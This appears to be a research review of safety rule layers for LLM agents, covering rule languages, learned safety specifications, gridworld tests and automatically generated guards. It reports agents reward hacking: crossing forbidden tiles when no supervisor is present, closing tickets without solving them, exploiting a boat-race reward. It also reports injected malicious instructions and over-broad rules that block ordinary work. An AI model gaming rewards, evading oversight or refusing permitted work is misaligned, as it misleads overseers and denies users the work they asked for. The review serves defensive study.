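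The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose a user tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The rule does nothing while the robot finds the mug, fills it, picks it up and finds the laptop. When the robot is about to pour, a short program checks whether the laptop is on a list of things that may get wet. The laptop isn't on the list, so the layer stops the robot. A houseplant is on the list, so the robot may water it. Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can require the user's confirmation, prompt the language model to reconsider, or trigger a fixed action.

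This is an action rule like those for Freeway. The list serves as its detector, and the rule relies on water landing where the robot pours it. It doesn't cover a robot that carries a full mug over the laptop and spills some.

If the rules list permitted objects, anything missing from the list counts as unsafe, so a robot moved to another home may refuse to water an unfamiliar plant. For agents that run code, Wang and colleagues suggest a detector that searches the program for deletion commands such as "rm". The detector would miss a program that deletes files in some other way.

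These rules are checked against the next action only, not what it may lead to. Two related systems cover longer sequences. Agent-C, from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), enforces rules about the order of actions, which could include "check the customer's identity before opening the account". Pro2Guard, as *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes it, models the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain and estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state. This resembles a probabilistic shield. The Markov chain would probably need new data for a new environment.

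### Results for code, robots and cars

Wang and colleagues tested their rule language in three domains. They based the rules for code on the test set's descriptions of the risks and took the driving rules from earlier work. They then asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write rules for the same domains.

| Domain | Hand-written rules | Result with hand-written rules | Result with o1's rules |
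|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25 rules for 750 risky requests | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Stopped 87% of risky code |
| Household robot | 12 rules for 250 risky tasks | No hazardous task completed | Caught 71% of risky tasks |
| Driving | 6 rules for 8 scenarios | No violations | No violation in 5 of 8 |

According to the paper, the hand-written rules stopped over 90 percent of unsafe code. The rules flagged 333 programs, which is only 79 percent of those the agent tried to run, but the share rises to 91 percent without two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false. The rules also lowered the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

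The 71 percent figure for o1's household rules is their recall, the share of dangerous cases they caught. The paper gives their precision, the share of alarms that were correct, as 95.56 percent, but contradicts this elsewhere by describing the same number as the share of risky cases stopped.

Some of o1's rules were too narrow. Its rule for protecting critical configuration files covered only the files and folders named in its examples. Others were too broad. One banned all pouring, including watering plants, and a driving rule stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle was within 5 metres. Newer models may write better rules, but o1's had the same two faults that hand-written rules have in an unfamiliar environment.

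The hand-written collision rule also uses a fixed distance, taking effect when a vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres. This may be too late at higher speeds or on ice.

### Which parts the domains share

All three domains use the same grammar, the same four responses and a few general triggers, such as "the agent has finished". The rules, most of the triggers and the programs that test the conditions differ between domains. An engineer can therefore reuse the language in a new domain but has to write these parts again.

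Wang and colleagues measure how general their rules are by counting the cases each one covers. The pouring rule alone prevents 96 risky scenarios, but all of them involve the same robot and the same action. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests generality more directly. Its researchers wrote AgentSpec rules for one set of office tools, applied them to another, and counted how many harmful actions the rules caught when the agent read text containing planted malicious instructions. The rules caught almost nothing outside the set they were written for. For example, a rule about sending a message to a Slack channel doesn't apply to a tool that sends email.

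The rules also depended on the agent. A list of permitted actions based on one model's normal behaviour blocked 50 to 90 percent of harmless Slack runs by two other models. The list recorded what one agent usually did, whereas the Pong blocker had worked with new agents because it learned which moves were dangerous. The paper uses these rules as a baseline for its own learned monitor, so the researchers had little reason to look for more general ones.

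More general rules are possible. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a company's written policy into rules for tool calls. In a simulated bank, checking whether the user had named the recipient covered seven of the nine goals that attackers pursued. But the detector still has to find the recipient in each tool's inputs. One condition applied only to inputs called "recipient", so the rule never took effect for tools that used another name. With that condition, harmful actions got through in 15 of 105 attacks in a simulated Slack workspace. A broader condition, meant to prevent the same outcome, checked every possible target and stopped all the harmful actions, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57 to 14 percent.

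A trained model can reduce the need to rewrite detectors. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested a model that judges whether a web agent's actions comply with a written policy. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from about 93 percent in domains it had trained on to 90.8 percent in a domain left out of training. However, it still misjudged about one case in eleven in the new domain, and someone has to write the policy.

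### Specifications learned from a warning light

Instead of asking a person for rules, Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, let the agent write its own. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It plans and carries out several episodes, following a short text called the specification.
2. After each episode, it receives the visible reward and a list of the steps that were dangerous, without any explanation.
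3. The language model compares the episodes and guesses what caused the warnings.
4. It rewrites the specification for the next round. The model itself does not change.

Gallego tested this on five of the AI Safety Gridworlds, which score agents with a hidden performance function. Each test had three rounds of three episodes. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's median hidden score in the last round across three tests. In "off switch", the agent must not disable a tile that may interrupt it. In "whisky and gold", it must avoid an item that makes its later moves mostly random.

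| Environment | Fixed instructions | Reflection on reward only | Reflection with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 38 | 35 | 43 |
| Off switch | 38 | 38 | 42 |
| Absent supervisor | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and gold | −4 | 44 | 44 |

The median number of warnings in the last round was zero in all five environments. In the boat race, the model was already safe with fixed instructions, and reflection on reward alone taught it to exploit the reward. The paper's text gives both tested models a score of 41 in the absent supervisor environment, but its results show 41 as the median only for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's three scores ranged from 17 to 41. In the off switch environment, Gemini scored 14 with or without warnings.

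Five text scenarios posed the same hazards in office work. In one, an agent could close support tickets without solving the problems. With fixed instructions, both models closed all ten this way, for a visible score of 30 and a hidden score of −10. With warnings, they learned to resolve the tickets, and both scores were 10. By the last round, neither model triggered a warning in any of the five scenarios.

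Gallego reused only the method. The agent started afresh in each environment, without a specification from any other, and many of the specifications were too specific to reuse. The one for the absent-supervisor environment includes "Never step on C cells", which doesn't help an agent that reviews documents while an auditor is away, although the hazard is the same. In the off-switch environment, the agent recorded an exact path of eight moves. In the side-effects grid, it learned that pushing the box from the north is dangerous and from the west is safe, which would be wrong in a grid with the corner on the other side. A more abstract statement, that high reward from crossing a forbidden cell is a trap, might help elsewhere, but nobody has tested it.

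The method also needs a detector in each environment to produce the warnings. Gallego plausibly argues that a reviewer can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to write the rule. However, the agent usually has to take the dangerous action before it can learn from the warning. One text scenario involves overwriting a database, which in a real company could destroy the data on the first attempt. The finished specification is only part of the agent's instructions, so nothing blocks an action that breaks it.

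### Language models in the gridworlds

If a language model understood safety in general, it might not need rules for each environment. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four models in text versions of nine gridworlds. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible actions, but no goal, reward or safety rule. The table gives two of the models' average visible and hidden rewards in the environments where these rewards differ.

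| Environment | GPT-5-mini, visible | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, visible | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Off switch | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |
| Side effects | 41.2 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| Boat race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Tomato watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

All four models took the short path across the forbidden tile whether or not the supervisor was there. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

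A high hidden score did not always reflect an understanding of safety. In "off switch", Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it let itself be interrupted, but its written reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. In a grid with a real item to collect and a different symbol for interruption, the same reasoning could lead to a different result.

The low scores also need careful interpretation, because nothing in the prompt showed that the tile was forbidden, and a person with the same information might have crossed it. To test whether missing instructions explained the failures, Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose sharply, from −9 to 22, but was still less than half of what the Thinking version scored without being told.

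General knowledge helped most with familiar dangers. On the island surrounded by water, all four models scored close to the maximum of about 45 without any training there, whereas the older learning algorithms had to learn by stepping into the water. In the lava world, the models averaged between −55 and −7, against a maximum of about 40. In one episode, GPT-5-mini moved up into lava because it misjudged its position as lined up with the gap. It needed a check of its position before each move, not an instruction to avoid lava. The one-step rule "do not step onto lava" would have blocked the mistake if paired with an accurate detector.

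Further training on the visible reward did not close its gap with the hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models, with up to 14 billion parameters. In the absent supervisor environment, the largest reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In the island environment, the smaller models learned to walk into the water because drowning ended the loss of 1 point per step. Larger models released since then may navigate grids better, but they still lack information about any local prohibition missing from their instructions and observations.

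### A new rule layer for every environment

If a language model can write a good rule layer for each environment in a few minutes, reusing an old one saves little work, and whether it carries over matters much less.

The best evidence for this argument comes from *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026). In a chess competition, 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses were due to illegal moves. The researchers had the same model write a program that checks whether a move is legal. They ran the program in a game until it failed, showed the model up to five failed moves with their error messages, and asked for a better version. A search procedure chose which version to improve next.

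The method produced a working program for each of 145 text games, after an average of 14.5 rounds of improvement. In new test games, all the moves were legal. With these programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games. Each game needed its own program, and so did each variant of a game. The standard version of Breakthrough, a board game, took 2 rounds of improvement, while a small-board version took 136. Lou and colleagues hope to build a library of reusable programs, which suggests they still see some value in carrying programs over.

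Rules that block illegal moves are easier to write than rules that block unsafe ones. A game reports an illegal move at once, and the mistake does no harm. Each move is also legal or illegal regardless of what follows, so the program never has to look ahead, and it would let a chess player give away the queen. But Yu and colleagues point out that a payment service may carry out a forbidden transfer without returning an error. A model that writes rules by trial and error would then have no error message to learn from.

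The tests could also have missed rare failures. If the moves are independent, ten error-free test runs of 1,000 moves each give 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 moves are illegal. That rate is low enough for a board game, but an agent that makes a million payments could still make up to about 300 forbidden ones.

Generated layers may sometimes carry over too. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) tested automatically improved safety layers on two benchmarks that weren't used to develop them. On one benchmark, every version got the best possible score on a measure of unsafe behaviour. An ordinary guard model got the same score, so the result doesn't show that anything specific to the improved layers carried over.

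### Errors in generated rules

A rule layer enforces wrong rules as strictly as right ones. Yu and colleagues measured how often a language model produces wrong rules when it extracts them from a written policy. They used simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and found structural defects in 37 percent of the airline's 79 candidate rules and 13 percent of the shop's 53.

The shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the customer had been identified, so no conversation could have got past that point. Other rules read inputs that their tools did not have, or required confirmation just to look up a flight. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

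Their program finds these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs, which takes milliseconds. After it repaired or rejected defective rules and merged duplicates, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop. Among calls that changed a booking or an order, the share that violated the policy fell from 66 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 31 to 6.9 percent for the shop.

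Such checks can't show whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. In a telephone company's policy, agents had to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is when the policy allowed them. The rule was well formed, so Yu and colleagues found the error only by replaying records of an agent without rules. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. A new environment has no such records until an agent has worked there without rules.

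People also have to write the conditions that rules may use in each domain and list which tools can satisfy them. This is much less work than writing every rule, but it is the step in which people supply knowledge of the environment.

Translation into formal languages has similar problems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and reports that on one benchmark, only 25 to 34 percent of translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. It also cites a study in which a rule layer blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review rates the certainty of most such findings as very low, since each rests on one or two studies.

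Formal proof can do part of the checking. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model write programs that test compliance with a policy, and verifies those programs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A person still has to confirm that the formal specification matches the policy. *Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan against formal rules before the agent calls any tool, and reports no violations in its tests. Its specifications also need manual validation, and its proofs assume that a written description of each tool correctly predicts what the tool does. If a booking service that used to only reserve seats starts charging cards, the rule "never charge without consent" is still right, but the proof relies on an outdated description of the tool.
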